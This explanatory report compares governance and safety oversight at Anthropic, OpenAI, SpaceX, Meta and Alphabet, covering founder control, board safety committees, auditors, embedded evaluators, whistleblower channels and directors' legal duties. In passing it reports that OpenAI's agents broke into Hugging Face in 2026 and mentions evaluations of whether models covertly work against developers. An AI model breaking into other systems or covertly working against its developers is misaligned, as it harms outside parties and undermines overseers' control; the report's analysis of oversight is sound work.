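The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

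Shortly before the listing, the trust had filled three of its four board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), named six directors in early October. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The others were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected and whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

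An empty seat matters because, under the rules before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the three trust-appointed directors wanted to delay a model and the other three wanted to release it, he would decide. With all four of the trust's seats filled, its directors could delay the model by four votes to three.

Anthropic's seven founders control most other shareholder votes through a company called Founder LLC. It holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC, so any four of them can decide how it votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion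 ordinary shares, including some stock options, or roughly 13% of the shares outstanding after the sale.

The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but it can replace directors who refuse to do so. If the trustees wanted him gone and two of the trust's four directors supported him, the trustees could replace those two, and the four could then outvote the rest of the board. The founders' 50.1% gives them no vote on those four seats.

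Anthropic's founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together, according to the blog thezvi's close reading of the prospectus. Employees get a special class of shares that carry votes only on certain matters, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity. Staff who sided with the founders against the trust could vote rather than threaten to leave, as OpenAI staff did to help bring Altman back.

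AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In October, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must come from the trust's unpublished agreement.

Public shareholders can't outvote either the founders or the trust. The structure therefore protects the trust much better from investors than from managers and staff acting together. That protection is useful if investors push for a rushed launch, but if a senior officer has misled the board, the trust may have to confront some of the same people who can overrule it.

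The trust's power to elect a majority of directors also makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic said it would use the resulting exemptions only for its nominating and governance committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that this lets Daniela Amodei sit on the committee. An executive could not normally help select directors in this way. The effect is probably limited, because the trust has the final say over four seats and the founders would control the other three anyway.

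Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, KSL reports, but it is less clear than at OpenAI who could stop a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. The trust has some direct influence. It must approve certain Risk Reports, and under the rules before the listing, Anthropic had to notify it before actions such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. On most questions, however, the trust would have to work through the directors it elects, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes it as able to stop company decisions.

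The founders' control would end if Founder LLC had fewer than three founders or their successors in it for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, Anthropic would cancel the founders' special share and the employees' voting shares without paying for them. Public shareholders would then have much more say over three seats, and the trust would still elect the other four.

### SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

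Musk's control of SpaceX is more secure than the Anthropic founders' control of their company, because he holds it alone and it covers the whole board. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (May 2026) describes Class A shares for the public, with one vote each, and Class B shares, with ten votes each. Musk controls the Class B shares, which alone elect a majority of the directors. He also elects the remaining directors as long as he has most of the combined votes.

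A founder whose shares carry ten votes each can hold half the votes with just over 9% of all shares. SpaceX's separate election for Class B holders makes it possible to control the board with an even smaller stake. If only 5% of SpaceX's shares were Class B and Musk held three fifths of those and no other shares, he would own 3% of the company and have about 21% of the combined votes, but would still choose most of the board. A board that considered dismissing him would have to act before he replaced its members.

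SpaceX told investors that it would be a controlled company and intended to use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's rules. Such companies can be exempt from having a majority of independent directors and from having independent directors set executives' pay and select board candidates, but their audit committees must still be independent. No exchange rule requires any company to have a safety committee, so even a company that used none of the exemptions could have no directors assigned to AI safety.

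Meta is also a controlled company. Its shares have the same ten-to-one voting structure as SpaceX's, and its audit and risk oversight committee handles safety along with financial reporting and other risks. Directors with that many subjects to cover may have little time for the details of a model's tests.

Page and Brin together have just over half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Neither has a majority alone, and Nasdaq treats shareholders as a controlling group only if they have publicly declared that they act together. The board can dismiss Pichai, but probably would not do so against the wishes of both founders. To settle a shareholder lawsuit over competition law, Alphabet agreed in 2025 to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. The committee could examine AI safety, but given its origins, it will probably spend much of its time on legal compliance.

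### The five boards compared

The table compares the boards by their members' ties, how they were appointed, their expertise and their sources of information. The figures for Meta and Alphabet are from 2025. The figures for OpenAI are correct if the appointments described above were the only changes to its board.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside directors | 1 of 9 | 2 of 7 seats | Musk and, before the listing, Shotwell | 1 of about 15 | 3 of 10, counting both founders |
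| Affiliated directors, by the broad definition | At least 4 | At least 1 before the listing | Several investors before the listing | At least 1 | At least 2 |
| Other outside directors | Up to 4 | Up to 3 before the listing, with 1 seat empty | Unclear | Up to about 13 | Up to 5 |
| Who elects most directors | The Foundation | The trust | Musk | Zuckerberg | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The board, which the Foundation can replace | The board, most of which the trust can replace | The board, which Musk can replace | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |
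| Outside experts on AI safety | Kolter and Christiano, on the Foundation's board | None among the trust's three choices by October | Unclear | None known | None known |
| Committee that handles safety | Safety and Security Committee | Safety and risk committee | Unclear | Audit and risk oversight committee | Probably the risk and compliance committee |
| Safety information from outside management | Independent evaluators, if they report to the committee | Outside reviews that the trust can request | Unclear | Internal audit, if it covers safety tests | Internal audit, if it covers safety tests |

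The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic differ most in which directors are the experts. At Anthropic, the directors who know most about AI safety are probably the Amodeis. Dario Amodei led safety work at OpenAI before he left, and his sister Daniela managed safety and policy teams there. The directors chosen by the trust have run large companies or their finances. If the Amodeis gave the board an incomplete briefing, the other directors might not notice. The trust may not make up for this, as thezvi judges it to be good for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

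OpenAI's two experts are outsiders and don't work for Altman, so they are better placed to challenge a misleading test result. But neither has a vote on the company's board, and they may be a minority on their committee.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often directors at any of the five companies hear about safety from anyone but management, especially if the company isn't publicly traded. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it doesn't have to publish much.

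### The argument over founder control

Anthropic told investors that its founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times reports. It argues that investors might otherwise force it to put profit first. It says it has given up money, for example by limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and by not building image and video generators. It called such generators commercially attractive but said it wanted to save computing power for its research and safety priorities. When the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

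Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the sale of Twitter to illustrate the pressure that Anthropic's legal form is meant to protect directors from. He told Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, could have considered more than the price.

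Google offered similar reassurance when it went public in 2004. Its founders said the share structure would protect long-term thinking from short-term investors, and its prospectus included the motto "Don't Be Evil". The motto was not legally binding, and critics accuse the company of abandoning it.

Critics of Anthropic's plan say nobody outside the company can enforce the founders' good intentions. Experts who spoke to Boston 25 News said the structure gives Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the founders and the trust might differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

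A founder's control can block shareholders' warnings as well as their pressure for profit. At Meta, shareholders raised concerns about children's safety at annual meetings for years, and the company resisted. Zuckerberg could ignore them because he had most of the votes. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, The Straits Times reports. A company without a controlling founder might not have listened either, since many investors would have voted with management.

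Both sides assume that investors mainly want faster growth. But Guo and Wang found that independent directors improved workplace safety mainly at companies with many long-term, employee-friendly investors. If AI safety works the same way, founder control removes investor pressure for caution as well as investor pressure to rush.

A founder whom no investor can remove can tell the board about a bad test result without fearing for his or her job. At the hypothetical company, such a founder could accept the $300 million in revenue lost to a six-week delay. The same security would also protect a founder who hid the result. Elizabeth Holmes controlled nearly all the votes at Theranos, and her directors did not stop her from misleading investors.

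## Proposals for giving directors their own safety information

Directors who hear about safety only from management will miss whatever management leaves out. Several proposals would give them a second source, such as an internal auditor, an outside evaluator or a protected channel for employees. A second source helps much less if management can suppress its reports.

### Two channels with one boss

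Suppose management suppresses a bad test result with probability s, and a second channel fails to deliver it to the board with probability q. (Here q is the chance of failure, rather than the chance of discovery as in the friendly-board example.) If the two failures are independent, the board misses the result with probability s × q. With s at 20% and q at 30%, a board that relies on management alone misses 20% of bad results, while a board with both channels misses 6%.

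The failures are unlikely to be independent if the chief executive appoints the second team and sets its budget. A chief executive with a reason to suppress a result also has a reason to lean on anyone else who might report it. Let r be the chance that this pressure works. The board then misses the result with probability

s × [r + (1 − r) × q]

When r is 70%, the board misses about 16% of bad results. The second channel cuts the board's misses by about 4 percentage points instead of 14. The share of the gain lost always equals r.

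| Second channel | Chance that it fails when management suppresses a result | Chance that the board misses the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| Independent of management (q = 30%) | 30% | 6% |
| Same boss (r = 70%, q = 30%) | 79% | 16% |
| Same boss, half as many errors of its own (r = 70%, q = 15%) | 75% | 15% |
| Half as exposed to the boss (r = 35%, q = 30%) | 55% | 11% |

When management can silence a team, making the team more independent helps the board more than making it more skilled. Halving the team's own errors lowers the board's misses by about one point, while halving the chief executive's power over the team lowers them by about five.

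The team's record can also mislead directors. The team fails only 30% of the time when management is not suppressing results, which brings its overall failure rate down to about 40%. A director who multiplied that by the 20% chance that management suppresses a bad result would expect the board to miss 8% of bad results, half the true figure.

A second channel is less independent of management if the two share a boss, a source of pay or evidence. For example, if testers delete four runs from the only set of logs, management and the second channel will both report the wrong figure, even if everyone in the second channel is honest.

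### Internal audit

Internal audit reports directly to the board, without going through the officers who brief it. In Schuett's comparison, a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate.

He suggests that auditors sit in on discussions of test results, because the people who run the tests often also build the model and want to release it. Auditors could also ask which dangers the company never tested for. They could use interviews and documents to check whether staff follow the substance of the safety framework or only meet its formal requirements. At the hypothetical company, an auditor with access to the logs could find the four excluded attacks without relying on the testers' account.

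Schuett accepts that internal auditing would slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an internal auditor would probably have found flaws in its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He argues that such delays can also benefit the company, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But Bard's mistakes were embarrassing rather than dangerous. A company that hides a danger well may lose nothing for years, so self-interest is a weak reason to expect developers to accept the delay.

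Managers often pressure internal auditors. In *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Miller and Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 heads of internal audit in North America. Of these, 55% said they had been told at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area. The survey doesn't show how often they obeyed, so it can't be used to estimate r. A board can lower r by appointing the head of internal audit itself, setting that person's pay and budget, and requiring board approval for dismissal.

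Few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. An auditor would need AI expertise to judge whether a test used the best available tools, but any careful auditor could notice that testers had looked for faults only in the attacks that succeeded.

Internal audit catches a modest share of the frauds that come to light. In ACFE's 2024 survey of 1,921 cases, internal auditors detected 14% and outside auditors 3%, while 43% surfaced through tips. Most of those cases were thefts, and the figures leave out frauds that nobody found or that the prospect of an audit deterred. Schuett cites research that links internal audit to stronger controls, but this may be because careful companies are more likely to have good auditors.

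Developers could improve their oversight substantially by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best risk-governance practices found among its peers would score 75% for risk governance, compared with a median of 20%. This gap was the widest of the four areas they scored.

### A safety committee with its own staff

If officers write the briefings for a committee of directors, the committee still depends on them for its information. It can get information independently when it has its own staff, who can read the logs and question testers without an officer's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees, so the useful questions are whom their members can send to investigate and what those people can see.

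The board appoints such a committee, and at a founder-controlled company the founder can replace its members. The committee's staff are easier to protect. The committee could hire them, set their pay and have the board fix their budget for several years, so that a chief executive could not cut it after an awkward report. They might still be lenient with the company if they hoped to work there later. A two-year bar on taking a job there would reduce that temptation, but it would also make scarce experts harder to recruit.

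Researchers have studied audit committees much more than safety committees. Khanna and colleagues' finding in favor of independent audit committees may not apply to safety committees, because audit committees also hear directly from outside auditors and often from internal ones. Their value may come as much from this better information as from their independence, so an independent safety committee without similar sources might achieve less.

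The hypothetical company's new model would earn $50 million a week, so five analysts paid $1 million a year each would cost less than one day's revenue. A mistake that needlessly delayed the model by a week would cost ten times the analysts' combined annual pay. A board that worries about cost should therefore spend more on good analysts.

### Outside auditors and who pays them

An outside auditor has no boss inside the company, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports the company's faults may lose its business. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC. The CNBC report appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

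A field experiment on pollution provides good evidence that how auditors are paid matters. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year study of 473 of these plants. About half chose and paid their own auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less.

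The researchers changed several things at once, so the payment may account for only part of the improvement. Measuring smoke is also easier than measuring whether a model is dangerous. But the experiment concerned false safety reports, so it is more relevant to AI developers than most research on financial audits.

AI developers could pay into a similar fund, but there are so few qualified evaluators that random assignment would often mean choosing between two or three groups. It would be simpler for the safety committee to select and pay the auditor. That would remove the chief executive's direct control, though the money would still come from the company.

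Business ties can also compromise an auditor. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. One evaluator it names, the consulting firm Accenture, also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on its models. Accenture is large enough not to depend on that partnership, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

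### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to test most models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the developer's own staff are using it. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to offer embedded evaluations. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Apollo notes that the problem arose long before there was a final version to test.

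An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and could compare a draft system card with the logs without going through the safety lead or senior officers. How much evaluators can see depends on the terms they negotiate with the company.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, nearly the same access as its own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six have company laptops and desks, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR has said in the past that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations.

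OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. In September Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of OpenAI's evaluators.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
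| Length | Not stated | Four months | Six weeks, with a second assessment planned for 2027 |
| Contact with employees | Encouraged | With employees OpenAI has approved; otherwise OpenAI must be told first | With employees OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No company veto; Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | No public results on models used only internally |

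METR's work at OpenAI covers misbehavior in a single large training run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and correct models during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. That check would be the most useful for detecting misreporting.

Restricting evaluators' contact with employees gives management some of the power that r measures. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist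 yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. Suppose a tester at the hypothetical company told an evaluator that nobody had checked the failed attacks for the fault. Unless the evaluator had the logs and could establish this independently, it could report only that the company had declined to confirm something. Even that report would be useful, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

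Time is another constraint. Researchers from METR and another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. (Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, but this account draws on the researchers' own report.)

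Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds customer data, legal advice and the design of its models even from METR, partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR can object publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much from a report. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners.

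Secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold information from directors than from the public. Directors already have to keep the company's secrets, so an evaluator could give the safety committee the full report and the public a redacted one. If the evaluator briefed the committee without officers present, the directors would also learn what management had refused to show.

### Protected channels for employees

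An employee who reports directly to the board bypasses everyone who would otherwise relay test results to the directors. Finance offers more evidence for this channel than for any other. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

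Money made a large difference. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But 82% of the whistleblowers whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly.

Internal channels seem to help as well. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed more than a million employee hotline reports from over 900 American companies. Companies with one standard deviation more reports had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over the next three years. This suggests that higher report counts mostly reflect employees' willingness to speak up rather than more misconduct. However, companies where employees trust the hotline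 may also be better run in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) recommended whistleblower protections as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose. California adopted such protections later that year in SB 53. The law requires large developers to let employees who work on the most serious safety risks report dangers anonymously, and to send monthly updates to whoever made the report. Developers must also share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused in them.

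This channel has several weaknesses:

- It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks. A tester would qualify, but a sales engineer who overheard the dispute about the four runs might not.
- Anonymity means little in a small team. If only three people knew about the excluded runs, the safety lead could probably guess who had complained.
- A quarterly report can arrive too late. An employee who complained just after one report might wait three months for the next, by which time the company could have released the model.
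- Officers receive the reports too. If the complaint accused only the safety lead, the chief executive would see it along with the directors.

A company could fix most of these problems by having an outside firm run the channel and send urgent reports straight to the head of the safety committee. The directors would still have to take the reports seriously. George Shultz, a Theranos director, heard about the company's problems from his grandson but believed its chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes.

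Fear can keep several potential whistleblowers silent at once. If four employees know about a misreport and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 34%. If a colleague's dismissal lowers each person's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 11%.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals could weaken both employee channels and embedded evaluations, whatever OpenAI's reason was. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the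 company, but it does not list outside evaluators.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which combines several of these proposals. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including whether they break into other systems.
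2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer matters most for misreporting because it gives directors three sources of information. If the chief executive suppressed 20% of bad results, the internal team and the outside auditor each failed to report 30%, and these failures were independent, the board would miss only 1.8% of bad results (20% × 30% × 30%). If a chief executive who suppressed a result could also silence both the team and the auditor half the time, the board would miss about 11%.

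The accord is voluntary. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and doesn't specify in detail what auditors must test. A company could therefore meet the accord's terms with an auditor who confirms that a monitoring system exists but never asks whether testers excluded any runs. More reports could make matters worse. Schuett warns that boards can suffer "assurance fatigue" when many checkers report without coordinating.

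Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced their outside evaluators, and both connected this work to the accord. On 3 December 2026 all the signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI, met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company will also "aim to have" its independent board committee meet by the January date to review compliance.

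The order of these deadlines could leave the choice of auditor to management, because a company that started from nothing could hire its auditor a month before the committee first met. The committee could correct this at its first meeting by taking over the auditor's contract and asking to see the full reports.

The committee's independence also depends on who can replace its members. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk both signed the accord, but signing it did not remove their power to replace directors.

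## Legal duties of directors and executives for safety statements

The White House accord is voluntary, but directors and companies also have duties that courts can enforce. Shareholders can sue directors who made no attempt to learn about a company's most serious risks, although directors with almost any reporting system usually win. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws banning false statements about catastrophic AI risks, with fines for the company. Chief executives and chief financial officers must certify their companies' accounts and can be imprisoned for false certification, but none of the three states requires an officer to certify a system card.

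### What shareholders must show

Almost all leading AI developers are incorporated in Delaware, according to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, so Delaware law governs what their directors owe shareholders. That law includes a duty of oversight, which requires directors to try in good faith to set up and heed a system for reporting serious risks. The duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that directors could be liable for a sustained failure to oversee their company.

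In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that directors can breach their duty of oversight by failing to set up any reporting system or by consciously ignoring the one they have. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job and were not just careless.

A shareholder brings such a case on behalf of the company, which receives any money recovered. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholder must also show that too many directors are compromised to make that decision fairly.

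In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019), then Delaware's chief justice, revived a shareholder's claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had given customers listeria and killed three of them. The shareholder built the case from board minutes. Managers knew of five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, but listeria does not appear in the minutes until February 2015, after a recall had begun. Before then, the directors were hearing only good news about food safety. In September 2014, an executive told them that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.

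Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors pointed out that the company had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. Strine answered that this showed only what managers were doing, and that the board of a company that makes only food needs its own way to hear about food safety. At this stage a court assumes the shareholder's factual claims are true, so he did not find that the directors had broken their duty. They settled for $60 million in 2020.

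The shareholder was also suing two executives, including the chief executive, Paul Kruse. A lower court had dismissed that claim because it found only seven directors who lacked independence, and the shareholder needed eight. Strine counted W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief, as the eighth. Kruse's father had hired Rankin as an assistant and promoted him, and the family had led a campaign that raised $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. Rankin had once voted against Kruse on whether one person should be both chief executive and chairman, but Strine reasoned that it is much harder to sue a friend than to vote against one. Unlike the stock exchanges' rules, Delaware's test of independence takes gratitude and friendship into account.

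### Boeing's directors and McDonald's officers

In 2021 a court allowed the claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX to proceed because shareholders had evidence of both kinds of breach. Before the first crash, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and its audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. Employees had no way to get a safety complaint to the directors. Managers raised safety with the board when they chose to, mostly in connection with production and sales. After the first crash, according to the complaint, the directors accepted management's assurances and treated the accident largely as a public relations problem.

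The judge, Morgan Zurn, also considered directors' statements to the press, in which they had allegedly described safety oversight that the board never carried out. Those statements suggested that the directors knew what they should have been doing, which helped to show bad faith. The parties settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with expertise in aviation or product safety. The directors' insurers paid the money, so the case probably improved Boeing's board more than it hurt the directors financially.

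In 2023 another Delaware judge, Travis Laster, extended the duty to officers. McDonald's shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. Laster ruled that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own areas and to report serious warnings upward. Officers know far more than directors about daily operations, so a duty limited to directors would leave out the people most likely to see a problem.

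The suit against Fairhurst still failed. Laster later found that the directors had responded to the warnings and faced no serious risk of liability themselves. They could therefore decide fairly whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst, so the shareholders could not sue on the company's behalf.

### An AI board that hears only from management

The hypothetical company that reported "22%, below threshold" might have no safety committee, no set time for discussing safety and no rule about what officers must report. If its model later caused a disaster, its shareholders could argue that its board was like Blue Bell's. A court would first have to accept that AI safety is as central to this company as food safety was to Blue Bell. Stanford Law School notes that no court has yet ruled on this, and that Delaware judges dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose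 product hackers used to get into thousands of customers' networks. Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor an ordinary business risk unless they ignored warnings in bad faith or the company broke a law. An AI developer's shareholders may have a better argument than SolarWinds' did, because California now requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

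If the hypothetical company sets up a safety committee and has the chief executive brief it every quarter, the claim will probably fail, even though the directors still hear only from management. Strine explains that shareholders usually lose because they have to concede that the board had a relevant committee, a reporting schedule or an outside monitor. The cases he lists include:

- a suit over pollution from coal ash, in which the board had relied on periodic reports from officers;
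- the suit over General Motors' ignition switch, in which the company had a system for reporting risks to the board and shareholders argued that it should have had a better one;
- a suit over backdated stock options, which managers had deliberately hidden from the audit committee.

The stock option case is the closest to the hypothetical company's situation. If the chief executive hid the four excluded runs from the committee, the directors' ignorance would protect them. Delaware judges ask whether directors tried to set up a reasonable system and leave most of its design to the board. The duty therefore gives directors a strong reason to create a safety committee, but little reason to give it staff or access to the logs.

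Directors face more legal risk once a warning has reached them. In 2019 a Delaware judge let a claim proceed against the directors of Clovis Oncology. The company's managers had made a cancer drug look more effective by counting patients whose improvement had not been confirmed by later scans, which the trial's rules did not allow. According to the complaint, the directors knew the rules and had seen reports showing that managers were breaking them. An AI board would be in a similar position if it read a footnote about four excluded test runs, knew that the company's framework required testers to check failed attacks as well as successful ones, and did nothing.

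The chief executive and the safety lead would have broken the duty that Laster described if they knew about the runs and kept quiet. But if the directors knew nothing, they could probably decide fairly whether to sue those officers, so a shareholder could not sue in the company's name. Shareholders therefore find it harder to sue officers who hide the truth from the board, unless most directors are as close to the chief executive as Rankin was to the Kruse family.

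Shareholders also need documents, and since March 2025 Delaware law has mostly limited them to formal records such as minutes and board papers, provided the company has them. Blue Bell's minutes were enough because they showed that the board never discussed listeria. At the hypothetical company, the minutes would show that the committee met, heard "22%, below threshold" and went on to other business.

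### SpaceX and Texas law

Elon Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so the Delaware cases do not bind its directors. Texas judges may consult those cases, and Texas has far fewer oversight cases of its own.

A Texas law passed in 2025 also makes such suits harder to bring and to win. A listed company can bar shareholders from suing on its behalf unless they together hold a minimum stake, which the company can set as high as 3%, or $30 billion of shares at a company worth $1 trillion. Shareholders must generally prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act outside the company's powers to hold one of its directors liable. Directors who ignored a clear warning that the company was breaking the law might still lose. A board like Blue Bell's, which never arranged to hear about safety, would have a better defense in Texas than in Delaware.

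Musk can also replace SpaceX's directors, so the board is unlikely to sue him on its own initiative. The state AI safety laws still apply to SpaceX's AI business because they cover developers wherever they are incorporated.

### Bans on false safety statements

*California SB 53* (2025) forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their safety frameworks. Only these larger developers face penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to impose them.

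The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The hypothetical company might not qualify if its officers sincerely believed the 22% figure but nobody had asked how the testers chose which runs to exclude. Ignorance is a weaker defense for a company under this law than for directors under the duty of oversight. The ban probably does not cover a chief executive who misleads the company's own board, because it applies to statements by the developer, and both the speaker and the listeners belong to the developer.

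Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that late amendments added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier version would also have required annual outside audits from 2030.

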